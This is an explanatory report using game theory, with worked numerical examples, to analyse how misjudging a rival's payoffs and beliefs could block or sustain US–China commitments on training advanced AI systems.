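# Misjudging a Rival's Payoffs in US–China AI Commitments

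## What does it mean to misjudge a rival's payoffs?

A state misjudges a rival's payoffs when it is wrong about how much the rival values the possible outcomes. In game theory, a payoff is the overall value of an outcome to a player, including its effects on safety, power and cost. The idea comes from the study of war and arms races, where scholars have long asked how two governments that would both rather avoid a conflict end up in one. Similarly, the United States and China might each prefer an AI agreement that both sides keep over any advantage from breaking it, and still fail to agree because at least one thinks the other wants to cheat.

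The suspicion may also be correct, in which case the government that refuses to sign has made no mistake at all.

The existing commitments are few and thin. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries up to then. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,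 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### An AI pledge as a game

Suppose each government can pledge not to train AI systems above an agreed scale until it can show that it can control them. It can make and keep the pledge, which game theorists call cooperating, or it can refuse to make it or break it, which they call defecting. Suppose also that each has to choose before it knows the other's choice, which is roughly the position of a government that cannot see into its rival's data centres.

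Each government can keep the pledge or race, so there are four possible outcomes: both keep it, both race, only the US races, or only China races. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the governments.

| | The rival keeps the pledge | The rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The state keeps the pledge** | 1 | −l |
| **The state breaks it** | g | 0 |

The payoffs of 1 for a pledge that both sides keep and 0 for an open race are conventions that set the scale. The information about a state's payoffs is in g and l. The temptation, g, is what a state gets by racing while the other side holds back. If a state holds back while the other side races, the exposure, l, is how much worse off it is than in an open race. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses the same four numbers but follows the usual military vocabulary, calling g the first-strike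 advantage and l the second-strike disadvantage.

Any set of valuations that ranks a kept pledge above an open race will fit this scale. Say a government rates a kept pledge at 60 points, an open race at 20, racing alone at 50 and holding back alone at 10. The gap between the kept pledge and the open race is 40 points. Racing alone is worth 30 points more than the open race, so g is 30/40, or 0.75. Holding back alone is worth 10 points less than the open race, so l is 10/40, or 0.25. If the kept pledge were worth 100 points and nothing else changed, the gap would be 80, g would drop to about 0.38 and l to about 0.13. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that, in general, both numbers shrink as two states gain more from peace over conflict.

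Washington and Beijing each have their own payoff table, with their own values of g and l. Each government roughly knows its own values but has to guess the other's.

### Above 1 and below 1

A state whose g is above 1, say 1.5, does better by breaking the pledge whatever the rival does, which makes breaking it a dominant strategy. If the rival keeps the pledge, the state gets 1.5 by breaking it and only 1 by keeping it. If the rival breaks the pledge, the state gets 0 by racing too and −l, which is worse, by holding back. When both states are in this position, they both race and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had kept the pledge. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately and each does better by confessing whatever the other does.

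Now let g be 0.75 for both states. If the rival races, racing is still the better reply, since 0 beats −l. But if the rival keeps the pledge, keeping it too is worth 1, while cheating is worth only 0.75. Neither state has a dominant strategy any more, because each wants to do whatever the other does. This is the assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

In both games, the exposure is above zero and both states prefer a kept pledge to a race. The games differ only in whether g is above or below 1, that is, whether a state would rather have a one-sided lead or an agreement that both sides honour. A government could reasonably prefer the agreement. It might think, for instance, that a system its own laboratories built in a hurry could slip out of its control, so a lead won by cheating would carry a danger that the pledge avoids.

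The two games have different stable outcomes. An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the race is stable, because either side gains by cheating when the other keeps the pledge. In the assurance game, a kept pledge is also stable, because a state that cheats lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.75. The race is still stable, because a state that stops racing on its own lowers its payoff from 0 to −l. Two governments can therefore be stuck in a race even though both would do better if they both kept the pledge.

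Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a case of this in his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch the smaller prize of a hare alone. A hare is worth the same whether the other man is waiting for the stag or chasing a hare too, so a hunter who deserts gains nothing from his partner's loyalty, and g on the scale above is 0. If half a stag is worth four hares, l is a third. The hunters have no reason to cheat each other, yet both may go home with hares because each doubts that the other will keep hunting the stag. The political scientist Jervis applied the story to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that without an authority above them to enforce agreements, even states that are content with the status quo have trouble achieving goals they know they share.

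Anyone drafting an agreement has to know which game it is for. In an assurance game, complying serves each side's interest as long as it has grounds for confidence that the other will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence makes things worse, because a state has the most to gain by cheating when it is sure its rival will comply, so the agreement has to change the payoffs. If inspectors were certain to catch a cheat, and the penalty lowered its payoff by 0.6 on the scale above, the temptation payoff would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 and the game would become an assurance game. Long dealings can have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe work by Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and others that treats international conflict as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which lasting cooperation depends on how well each side can observe the other and how much each cares about the future.

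g therefore depends on both the state and the particular agreement. The same government might cheat on a pledge without inspections but keep the same pledge if it included them.

### The mistake itself

A state with a g below 1 is a security seeker, and one with a g above 1 is an exploiter. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky call them "normal" and "bad" types.) A government misjudges its rival's payoffs, in the sense that matters for an AI agreement, when it mistakes a security seeker for an exploiter.

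Suppose both governments have a g of 0.75 and an l of 0.25, but Washington believes that Beijing's g is 1.5. Washington concludes that Beijing will race whatever happens, since racing is an exploiter's dominant strategy. Washington then expects −0.25 if it holds back and 0 if it races, so it races. If Beijing anticipates this, it races too. Each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have received if both had held back, even though both preferred the agreement to a one-sided lead. The psychologist Scott Plous called a rivalry in which both sides make this mistake a perceptual dilemma. To an observer who sees only the two governments' actions, it looks exactly like a prisoner's dilemma.

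The definition concerns only how the rival ranks two outcomes, a one-sided lead and a kept agreement. It doesn't cover whether the rival is friendly, honest in other matters or modest in its aims. A state with a g of 0.9 wants the lead very much. Without an agreement it would race hard, and its officials would often sound like an exploiter when they talked about AI, but it would still keep a pledge that it expected the other side to keep. Evidence that China or the United States wants to lead the world in AI therefore doesn't settle whether its g is above or below 1. The size of the error is also a poor guide to the harm. A government that puts its rival's g at 0.9 when it is really 0.2 has made a large error, but it is still right that the rival would keep such a pledge. One that puts g at 1.1 when it is really 0.9 has made a small error, but it wrongly concludes that no promise from the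 rival is worth having.

Governments are seldom certain whether a rival is an exploiter or a security seeker, so it is more realistic to speak of the probability they assign to each. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance of facing an exploiter, and then turns out to have faced a security seeker, has not necessarily judged badly, because the evidence may have supported 30 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not have to decide whether such a belief is justified, since they observe that their results are the same whether the probability is the true one or just what the other side believes, for whatever reason. But the distinction matters when asking whether Washington and Beijing are wrong about each other. Reasonable doubt and unfounded suspicion can wreck the same agreement, but only unfounded suspicion is an error that a government could have avoided with the evidence it had.

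The opposite mistake is to take an exploiter for a security seeker. The trusting state keeps the pledge and receives −l, while the exploiter receives g. If falling behind in AI meant lasting subordination to the other power, l would be very large, and a government could defend considerable suspicion for that reason alone.

Scholars of international relations disagree about which kind of state is more common. Kenneth Waltz, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky count as a "defensive realist", held that states usually seek security, and that a state of war can exist even if they all want only safety. "Offensive realists" such as John Mearsheimer put more weight on expansion and competition. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the two camps are closer than the labels suggest, because Mearsheimer also holds that fear of others' intentions can push states into conflicts they would rather avoid.

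### Wrong about what a rival can do, or has done

A government can know its rival's preferences perfectly and still be wrong about the rival's capabilities, such as how many advanced chips it has, how good its engineers are, or how soon it could catch up. It can also be wrong about the rival's actions and conclude that the rival has cheated when it has not. For example, analysts might see a huge new data centre in satellite pictures and mistake a permitted commercial project for a forbidden training run.

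Bessent's remarks of 20 November 2026, as AsiaOne reported them, contain a judgement of each sort, and any one of the three could be false while the other two were true. He said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, which is a judgement about capabilities. He spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, which concerns actions. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect their understanding on military AI. This amounts to a claim about payoffs, that both sides would rather keep that commitment than gain an edge by dropping it.

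Capabilities, actions and preferences also call for different evidence. Chip counts and benchmark scores help in judging capabilities, and inspections and incident channels help in judging actions. Bessent has named avoiding misunderstandings as one purpose of US–China work on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Preferences are harder to observe. Two governments could know the location of every advanced chip and still disagree about what each would do with a lead.

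Terms vary across the literature, which can confuse newcomers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or its capabilities, which this report treats separately. They use "misperception" only for misread actions, and remark that Jervis's best-known book, which has "misperception" in its title, deals mostly with what they call mistrust. Their third term, "misunderstanding", means uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how far it trusts, so it involves second-order beliefs (one side's beliefs about the other side's beliefs).

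They illustrate the terms with Athens and Sparta. Mistrust would be Sparta's uncertainty about whether Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese or how strong its navy was. Misperception would be Sparta mistaking a rash move by a junior Athenian commander for Athenian policy. Misunderstanding would be Sparta seeing a naval build-up as aggression while Athens regarded it as routine and assumed that Sparta did too. Their modern parallel is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo and China treated as a serious escalation.

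A government that misjudges its rival's capabilities or actions can misjudge the rival's payoffs as a result. A state with no hope of winning a race gains less by starting one, so a government that overrates its rival's laboratories may also overrate the rival's temptation to start a race. Misreading the rival's actions distorts a government's view of the payoffs more directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a version of the game in which one state moves first and the other sees its move imperfectly, so that cooperation sometimes looks like defection. A state that sees apparent defection becomes more likely to think its rival is an exploiter, even when the rival cooperated.

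## When does a wrong belief about the rival change the outcome?

A government can be badly wrong about its rival's preferences and still make the choice it would have made with perfect knowledge. The political scientist Arthur Stein explains in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), developing a result he first published in 1982, that a state with a dominant strategy, such as an exploiter, doesn't need to predict what its rival will do. Its best choice is the same either way, so a mistake about the rival's preferences can change what the state expects to happen but not how it acts.

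Stein's main example is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940–41. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in a large study of international crises, had classified it as "deadlock", a game in which each side would rather fight than compromise. Each government might have expected the other to back down and been surprised by the war, but each would have stood firm even if it had known the other would too. Stein therefore warns against treating surprise as evidence that a mistake caused a conflict. He thinks that Moscow failed to foresee how strongly Washington would react to the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but would almost certainly have invaded anyway because regional politics drove the decision.

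The same holds for an AI pledge. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China would cheat, but the United States has a g of 1.5 and would cheat whatever China did. Convincing those officials of China's good faith would not make them keep the pledge. They would still race, but would expect a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0.

### The four cases

A state can be a security seeker or an exploiter, and it can believe its rival is either. The table shows what the state does in each case, with g set to 0.75 for a security seeker and 1.5 for an exploiter, and l set to 0.25 for both. The numbers in brackets are the payoffs from the better choice and the worse one.

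| | It believes the rival is a security seeker | It believes the rival is an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **The state is a security seeker** | Keeps the pledge, if it expects the rival to keep it too (1 against 0.75) | Breaks the pledge (0 against −0.25) |
| **The state is an exploiter** | Breaks the pledge, if it expects the rival to keep it (1.5 against 1) and also if it does not (0 against −0.25) | Breaks the pledge (0 against −0.25) |

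Only a security seeker acts differently depending on what it believes about the rival, so only a security seeker's mistakes change the outcome. If it overrates the rival's temptation, the mistake destroys cooperation only when the rival is also a security seeker, since otherwise the belief would be correct. If it wrongly trusts an exploiter, it keeps the pledge and ends up with −0.25 instead of 0.

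Anyone who blames mistrust for the lack of a US–China AI agreement is therefore making a claim about both governments' preferences as well as their beliefs. Proof that each government thinks the worst of the other would not be enough to support that claim, because two exploiters would also think the worst of each other, correctly.

### Few situations, but this is one of them

Stein went further and argued that mistakes about preferences cause avoidable conflict in only a few situations. His analysis includes an "opportunist" state, which is neither a security seeker nor an exploiter. It defects if it expects its rival to cooperate, but backs down if it expects the rival to stand firm. These are the preferences in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

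Stein asked what happens when a state without a dominant strategy wrongly thinks that its rival has one. He found only two cases in which this error leads to mutual defection that accurate beliefs would have prevented. In one, a security seeker mistakes another security seeker for a state that will always defect. In the other, an opportunist mistakes a security seeker for a state that will always give way. Stein suggests that Germany may have made this second mistake about Britain in July 1914.

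Some mistakes even prevent war, because an opportunist that wrongly thinks its rival will never back down will back down itself. Stein suggests that the Soviet Union may have withdrawn its missiles during the Cuban missile crisis because it overestimated America's readiness to fight. He complains that scholars often blame misperception for wars but never credit it with cooperation, and argues that anyone who studies only the crises that ended in war will misjudge the overall effect of misperception.

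This is a useful corrective, but it offers little comfort about AI. In one of Stein's two dangerous cases, a security seeker mistakes another for an aggressor, which is the mistake at issue here. "Few situations" also refers to the kinds of game in which a mistake does harm, and Washington and Beijing could still be in one of them.

Stein's most reassuring finding, that misreading an adversary tends to help the two sides avoid war, is also limited to the nine games that Snyder and Diesing found in real crises. Those games include the prisoner's dilemma and chicken but not the assurance game, the one game in which two security seekers can frighten each other into a race.

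He also argues that if two states without dominant strategies each think the other has one, both will tend to defer, and their errors will help them coordinate. That is plausible in chicken, where a driver who is sure the other will not swerve does best to swerve. But in an assurance game, a state that expects defection gains nothing by deferring, so two security seekers that mistake each other for exploiters will both defect. This is the perceptual dilemma Plous described.

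### When only one side is afraid

Suppose only Beijing makes the mistake, and both governments have a g of 0.75 and an l of 0.25. Washington correctly believes Beijing is a security seeker and expects it to keep the pledge, while Beijing thinks Washington will race whatever happens. So Washington keeps the pledge and Beijing breaks it. Beijing gets 0.75, when it would have got 1 by keeping the pledge, and Washington gets −0.25.

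Washington now has to decide whether Beijing broke its pledge as an exploiter or as a frightened security seeker. Suppose Washington initially put the chance that Beijing was an exploiter at 10 per cent, and thought that only 5 per cent of security seekers in Beijing's position would be frightened enough to cheat. Out of 1,000 such rivals, all 100 exploiters would cheat, and so would 45 of the 900 security seekers. Washington should now put the chance that Beijing is an exploiter at 100 in 145, or about 69 per cent.

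If Washington had realised how threatening it looked, it would have drawn a milder conclusion. If it had thought that 30 per cent of security seekers would cheat out of fear, it would have expected 270 such cheats among the 1,000, alongside the 100 exploiters. The chance that it faced an exploiter would then have risen only to 100 in 370, or 27 per cent. A government that struggles to imagine anyone being afraid of it will therefore see a rival's defensive act as more sinister.

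All of this can happen even when officials are rational. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) modelled an arms race and found that escalation can give a rival good reason to be more afraid, even if nobody has a psychological bias.

If Beijing can see that Washington kept the pledge, it has evidence that its own fear was misplaced. An exploiter never keeps the pledge, so Washington must be a security seeker, and Beijing has reason to trust it. Washington, however, now has reason to distrust Beijing.

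If Washington had known about Beijing's fear, it would have expected Beijing to cheat and would have raced too, for a payoff of 0 instead of −0.25. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this holds generally when each side knows how much the other trusts it. If one state mistrusts its rival too much, the race is the only equilibrium, even if everyone knows that the mistrustful state is itself a security seeker.

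### How much doubt is too much?

So far, each government has been sure of what it believes about its rival's preferences. Now let p be the probability that a security seeker gives to its rival being an exploiter. Assume for the moment that the rival will keep the pledge if it is a security seeker. The state's expected payoffs are:

- from keeping the pledge: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−l)
- from breaking it: (1 − p) × g + p × 0

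Against a security seeker, keeping the pledge is better by 1 − g. Against an exploiter, it is worse by l. The state should therefore keep the pledge if (1 − p)(1 − g) is at least as large as pl, which rearranges to

**p ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)**

The right-hand side is the mistrust threshold, the highest probability of facing an exploiter at which a security seeker will still cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same threshold, in slightly different notation, from their one-shot version of the security dilemma.

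If g is 0.5 and l is 2, the threshold is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. These values might describe a government that has only a moderate wish to cheat but thinks falling behind would be a disaster. By keeping the pledge, the government gains 0.5 if the rival is a security seeker and loses 2 if it is an exploiter. Since the loss is four times the gain, keeping the pledge is worthwhile only if the rival is at least four times as likely to be a security seeker as an exploiter.

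If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is an exploiter, keeping the pledge is worth 0.7 and breaking it 0.45. At 30 per cent, breaking the pledge becomes the better choice, because keeping it is worth 0.1 and breaking it 0.35.

The threshold falls as either g or l rises. A state with a g of 0.75 and an l of 0.25, as in earlier examples, has a threshold of 0.5, so it can tolerate a 50% chance that its rival is an exploiter. Rousseau's hunters, with a g of 0 and an l of a third, have a threshold of 0.75, so a hunter should stay at his post even if the other man has only a 25% chance of staying at his.

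Stein's result is the limiting case. As g rises towards 1, the threshold falls to zero, and above 1 a state will not cooperate however much it trusts its rival.

As with errors about g, a large error about p can do less harm than a small one. With a threshold of 20 per cent, a government that puts the chance of an exploiter at 18 per cent when it should say 2 will still keep the pledge, while one that says 22 when the evidence supports 18 will break it. To show that exaggerating the other's bad intentions changes what Washington or Beijing does, one therefore has to show that the exaggeration raises its estimate above its threshold. That threshold is low for a government that is very afraid of falling behind.

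All of this assumes that the two governments choose without seeing each other's choice. Stein points out that a state that can respond to what its rival has already done doesn't need to guess, unless it expects the rival to behave differently in future. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the state that moves first gets nothing by cheating if its rival can see a broken pledge and will respond by racing. The threshold then no longer depends on g and becomes 1/(1 + l). With an l of 2, it rises from 0.2 to about 0.33.

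The improvement depends on the rival being able to tell whether a pledge has been kept. In the same example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that a kept pledge will look like a broken one, the first mover's threshold is about 0.26. If the chance is one in six, the threshold returns to 0.2.

### Fear of the other side's fear

The formula also depends on a security seeker on the other side keeping the pledge. A security seeker will do so only if it trusts its rival enough, so each government needs to estimate how much the other trusts it.

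Call the two states A and B, and give A the same g of 0.5 and l of 2. A is 90 per cent sure that B is a security seeker. If that were its only worry, it would cooperate, since 10 per cent is well below its threshold of 20 per cent. But A also thinks there are even odds that B, if it is a security seeker, is too afraid of A to cooperate. The chance that B defects is then the chance that it is an exploiter plus the chance that it is a frightened security seeker:

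0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

A's payoff depends on what B does, not why, so A should compare the total chance that B defects with its threshold. If that chance is 55 per cent, keeping the pledge is worth −0.65 to A and breaking it about 0.23, so A defects even though A is nearly certain that B wants the agreement. Given a 10 per cent chance that B is an exploiter, A could cooperate only if it thought that at most about one in nine security seekers would defect out of fear.

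A may be wrong about this. Perhaps B trusts A completely and was about to keep the pledge. A has then judged B's preferences correctly and misjudged only B's beliefs, but the agreement fails just as it would have if A had mistaken B for an exploiter. The remedy is different, though, because A needs evidence that B trusts it. More evidence of B's good intentions would hardly help, since even if A were certain that B was a security seeker, it would still see a 50 per cent chance of defection.

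*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* makes the general point that a player who is not hostile may be unable to rule out that his opponent thinks he is hostile. Models of AI agreements have not explored this much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence as a single choice by two players. It conjectures that information about each other's beliefs will affect whether a moratorium is rational, but leaves this effect to future work.

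### How a small doubt can spread

If B might defect because it fears that A will, then A might defect because it fears B will act on that fear, and B might defect because it fears A's reaction in turn. Economists have studied when this chain dies out and when it destroys cooperation altogether.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that each know their own payoffs from arming but not the other's. Security seekers vary in how nervous they are, while the few exploiters will arm in any case. Their presence is enough to make the most nervous security seekers arm, which makes the slightly less nervous ones arm, and so on. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a simple version in which the costs of aggression are spread evenly across a range.

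In this version, a small risk of meeting an exploiter can lead every security seeker to defect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being an exploiter and is otherwise a security seeker, whose mistrust threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to about 83 per cent. Security seekers with a threshold below 5 per cent defect because of the exploiters. That raises the chance that a rival defects to about 11 per cent, so everyone with a threshold below 11 per cent defects too. Repeating this step raises the chance of defection to 17, 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100 per cent. Even a state that would have cooperated at an 80 per cent risk of meeting an exploiter ends up racing, although the true risk is 5 per cent.

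This result depends on some states being very nervous. If no security seeker had a threshold below 20 per cent, the 5 per cent of exploiters would not frighten anyone and the chain would never begin. Baliga and Sjöström note that the chain also cannot occur in Kydd's model, which has only two types of state, if exploiters are rare enough. It also does not occur if everyone knows one side's preferences. If Beijing could make its payoffs plain to everyone, a small doubt about Washington's would not be enough to make a race certain.

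Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a bleaker conclusion by assuming a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, neither country knows whether the two are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The answer depends on a single fact that affects both, such as whether military technology favours attack. For an AI pledge, that fact might be how decisive a lead would be. Each country estimates it with a small error and cannot see the other's estimate.

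Suppose the fact is a number on a scale. At 0 or below, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0, it is an assurance game with the familiar g of 0.5 and l of 2. In one of the cases that Acharya and Ramsay consider, one country observes the number exactly and the other is off by up to some small amount, which can be 1 here. Each country therefore thinks that the other's reading could be anywhere within 1 of its own, with every value equally likely. The unravelling goes as follows:

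1. A country with a reading below −1 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it defects.
2. With a mistrust threshold of 0.2, a country will cooperate only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will. It therefore has to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other's reading is above −1. This requires a reading of its own of at least −0.4, so all countries with readings below −0.4 defect.
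3. Both countries can work this out. Each now has to be 80 per cent sure that the other's reading is above −0.4, which requires a reading of at least 0.2.
4. The same reasoning raises the bar to 0.8, then to 1.4, and by another 0.6 at every further step.

The bar rises without limit, so no reading is high enough to justify cooperating. A country with a reading of 10 is certain that the game is an assurance game, certain that the other country is certain of this, and so on for several more layers. It still defects, because the bar passes 10 at the nineteenth step. Acharya and Ramsay prove that in every game of this class the only equilibrium is for both countries to defect, whatever they observe and however small the errors are.

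### Why the threshold of one half matters

The bar rises in this example because the threshold is below one half. Each country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other's reading is lower than its own. If the other will defect whenever its reading is lower, the country faces at least a 50 per cent chance of defection, which is too high for a threshold of 0.2. If the threshold were above one half, the country could accept a 50 per cent chance, and the chain of reasoning would stop.

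Game theorists describe this with the idea of risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed. The assurance game has two equilibria, one where both states keep the pledge and one where both race. Keeping the pledge is better for both, but racing may be safer for a state that has no idea what the other will do. When the two states have the same payoffs, the race is risk-dominant if a state would race when the other is equally likely to keep or break the pledge. This happens when l is greater than 1 − g, or equivalently when the mistrust threshold is below one half.

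With a g of 0.5 and an l of 2, keeping the pledge on a coin toss is worth −0.5 and breaking it is worth 0.25, so the race is risk-dominant. For Rousseau's hunters, the stag is. Acharya and Ramsay give a numerical example in which the threshold is two-thirds. They find an equilibrium in which both countries cooperate as long as their readings are above a little more than twice the largest possible error. (Their general condition concerns how likely each country thinks it is that the other has seen something worse. It amounts to risk dominance when errors are equally likely in either direction, as they are here.)

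An agreement that leaves a state less exposed when it keeps its word can therefore do more than make that state slightly more willing to sign. With g at 0.5, cutting l from 2 to 0.4 would raise the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.56. Keeping the pledge would then be the safer choice, and a small doubt would no longer necessarily spread.

### Can the two sides talk their way out?

The two models differ on the effect of talk. Baliga and Sjöström found that if exploiters are rare enough, exchanging costless messages can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. This is surprising because every state wants its rival to hold back, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In their equilibrium, the most peaceable and most aggressive states both send a friendly message. States in between send a hostile one, because they care most about knowing what the rival will do, and a hostile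 message removes the uncertainty. When both sides send friendly messages, each can rule out that the other belongs to this middle group. Peaceable states then cooperate, accepting the small risk that the other is an exploiter.

Acharya and Ramsay found, by contrast, that talk changes nothing in the cases they could solve. In one, only one country can speak, and it has a finite number of messages. In the other, each country can send one of two messages, and the mistrust threshold is low enough. They attribute the difference to the source of the uncertainty. When each country's payoffs depend on facts particular to that country, different types of country have reasons to send different messages. When both countries' payoffs depend on the same uncertain fact, those reasons no longer differ, but the incentive to deceive remains.

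US–China AI talks could involve both kinds of doubt. Each government may be unsure how badly the other wants to dominate, which is a doubt about the rival's payoffs. Neither knows how large an advantage a lead in AI would bring, a fact that affects them both. Baliga and Sjöström's result gives some hope that dialogue could reduce the first doubt, but Acharya and Ramsay's suggests that assurances alone may do little about the second.

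### How far does this contradict Stein?

Stein found that mistakes about preferences rarely cause avoidable conflict, while Acharya and Ramsay found that tiny errors can make cooperation impossible. In both accounts, an exploiter, meaning a state that knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma, defects whatever it believes about its rival. They disagree about how large an error can be before it stops a security seeker from cooperating.

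In Stein's analysis, a security seeker must be plainly wrong about its rival before the mistake does harm. He assumes each state has a definite belief about its rival's preferences, and he doesn't follow the chain of beliefs about beliefs. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two countries can both be right about the game, and right that the other knows it, and still fail to cooperate. Their result shows that avoidable conflict can arise in a way Stein's analysis misses, but not that this is common.

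The proof may not describe real governments, because it requires both sides to reason about each other's reasoning without end, and no government follows even nineteen steps. In the worked example, countries that stopped at the fourth step, and expected their rivals to do the same, would cooperate whenever their readings were comfortably above 1.4. Acharya and Ramsay treat the long chain of beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions, and they say their model cannot show when its assumptions hold in the real world. In their view, it fits the outbreak of the First World War but not the Second, when Germany really was dissatisfied with the status quo.

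The first few steps are much easier to believe. A government that thinks the temptation to cheat on AI is close to 1 has good reason to worry that its rival is slightly more pessimistic, and about what the rival thinks the government believes. Small errors are most dangerous when the temptation is near 1, and when the exposure is so high that the mistrust threshold is well below one half.

In a 2005 book quoted by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd agreed with Stein that such tragedies are rare. His one-shot model implied that conflicts between two security seekers would be a small share of all conflicts, and that the share would shrink as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not be true when states deal with each other repeatedly. Even if such tragedies are rare overall, any AI race between Washington and Beijing will be one if both are security seekers.

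## Which game are the United States and China really playing over AI?

Whether Washington and Beijing misjudge each other depends on their true payoffs, which no outsider can observe. Researchers have tried to work out what those payoffs should be from how AI might help or harm a country. Their models, most of which have appeared since late 2024, disagree. In some, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and suspicion is justified, while in others it is an assurance game and suspicion may be all that prevents an agreement.

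Most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe, how much a state would gain by winning, and how bad the catastrophe would be.

### What turns one game into the other

Suppose a state breaks an AI pledge while its rival keeps it. Let r be the probability that the state's rushed programme causes a catastrophe, for instance because a system escapes human control. Let W be what winning alone is worth if there is no catastrophe, and C what a catastrophe costs, both on the scale where a kept pledge is worth 1 and an open race 0. The temptation is then the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

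**g = (1 − r)W − rC**

Suppose W is 3 and C is 7. If r is 10 per cent, g is 2.7 − 0.7 = 2, and the state is in a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 25 per cent, g is 2.25 − 1.75 = 0.5, and the state is in an assurance game. The threshold between the two games is an r of 20 per cent. The state's ambition and honesty are the same in both games, and only its estimate of the danger differs.

In general, g equals 1 when r is (W − 1)/(W + C). The table shows the risk above which a state would rather keep the pledge than win alone.

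| | Catastrophe costs 7 | Catastrophe costs 97 |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning alone is worth 1.5** | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| **Winning alone is worth 3** | 20% | 2% |
| **Winning alone is worth 10** | 53% | 8.4% |

If winning alone is worth less than 1, the game is an assurance game even when racing is perfectly safe.

For simplicity, the formula values an open race at 0 however dangerous racing is, although two states that race can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that an open race carries the same risk r and is worth 0 only if it ends safely. The dividing line stays at 20 per cent, because it depends only on whether racing alone beats a kept pledge. But the open race is now worth less, so the gap between it and a kept pledge widens and g moves closer to 1. In the example, g falls from 2 to about 1.6 at a risk of 10 per cent, and rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 at 25 per cent.

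### Models that find a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives the larger prize, while the other receives a smaller one. A country improves its chance of coming first if it accelerates and the other does not. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

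In an invented example, the first prize is worth 100, the second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone wins three times in four. If both countries go slowly, each can expect 60. Suppose acceleration by either or both lowers each country's payoff by 10. A country then gets 70 by accelerating alone, 50 if both accelerate and 30 if it alone holds back. Both g and l are 2, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is 40, those payoffs are 40, 20 and 0. Both g and l are 0.5, and the game is an assurance game. The game changes when the reduction reaches 20, because the head start is worth 20, an extra 25 per cent chance of a prize that is 80 points larger.

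The paper's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate the cost, so they do not say which result applies to the real world. They also assume that somebody will certainly build AGI, so "cooperation" means a slower race rather than a halt.

In a second version, the countries collect interim returns each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is again 10, so the head start is worth 10 more than the risk, and each country must choose one pace permanently. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, mutual caution is stable only if it earns a country at least 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 10 points more. A pledge that holds while AGI is remote could therefore collapse as AGI gets close. It is not obvious why caution would earn more than accelerating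 alone, even in the short run. The requirement is easier to meet if each country can detect a breach and respond by accelerating permanently. Mutual caution then only has to earn more per round than mutual acceleration, as long as AGI is remote enough.

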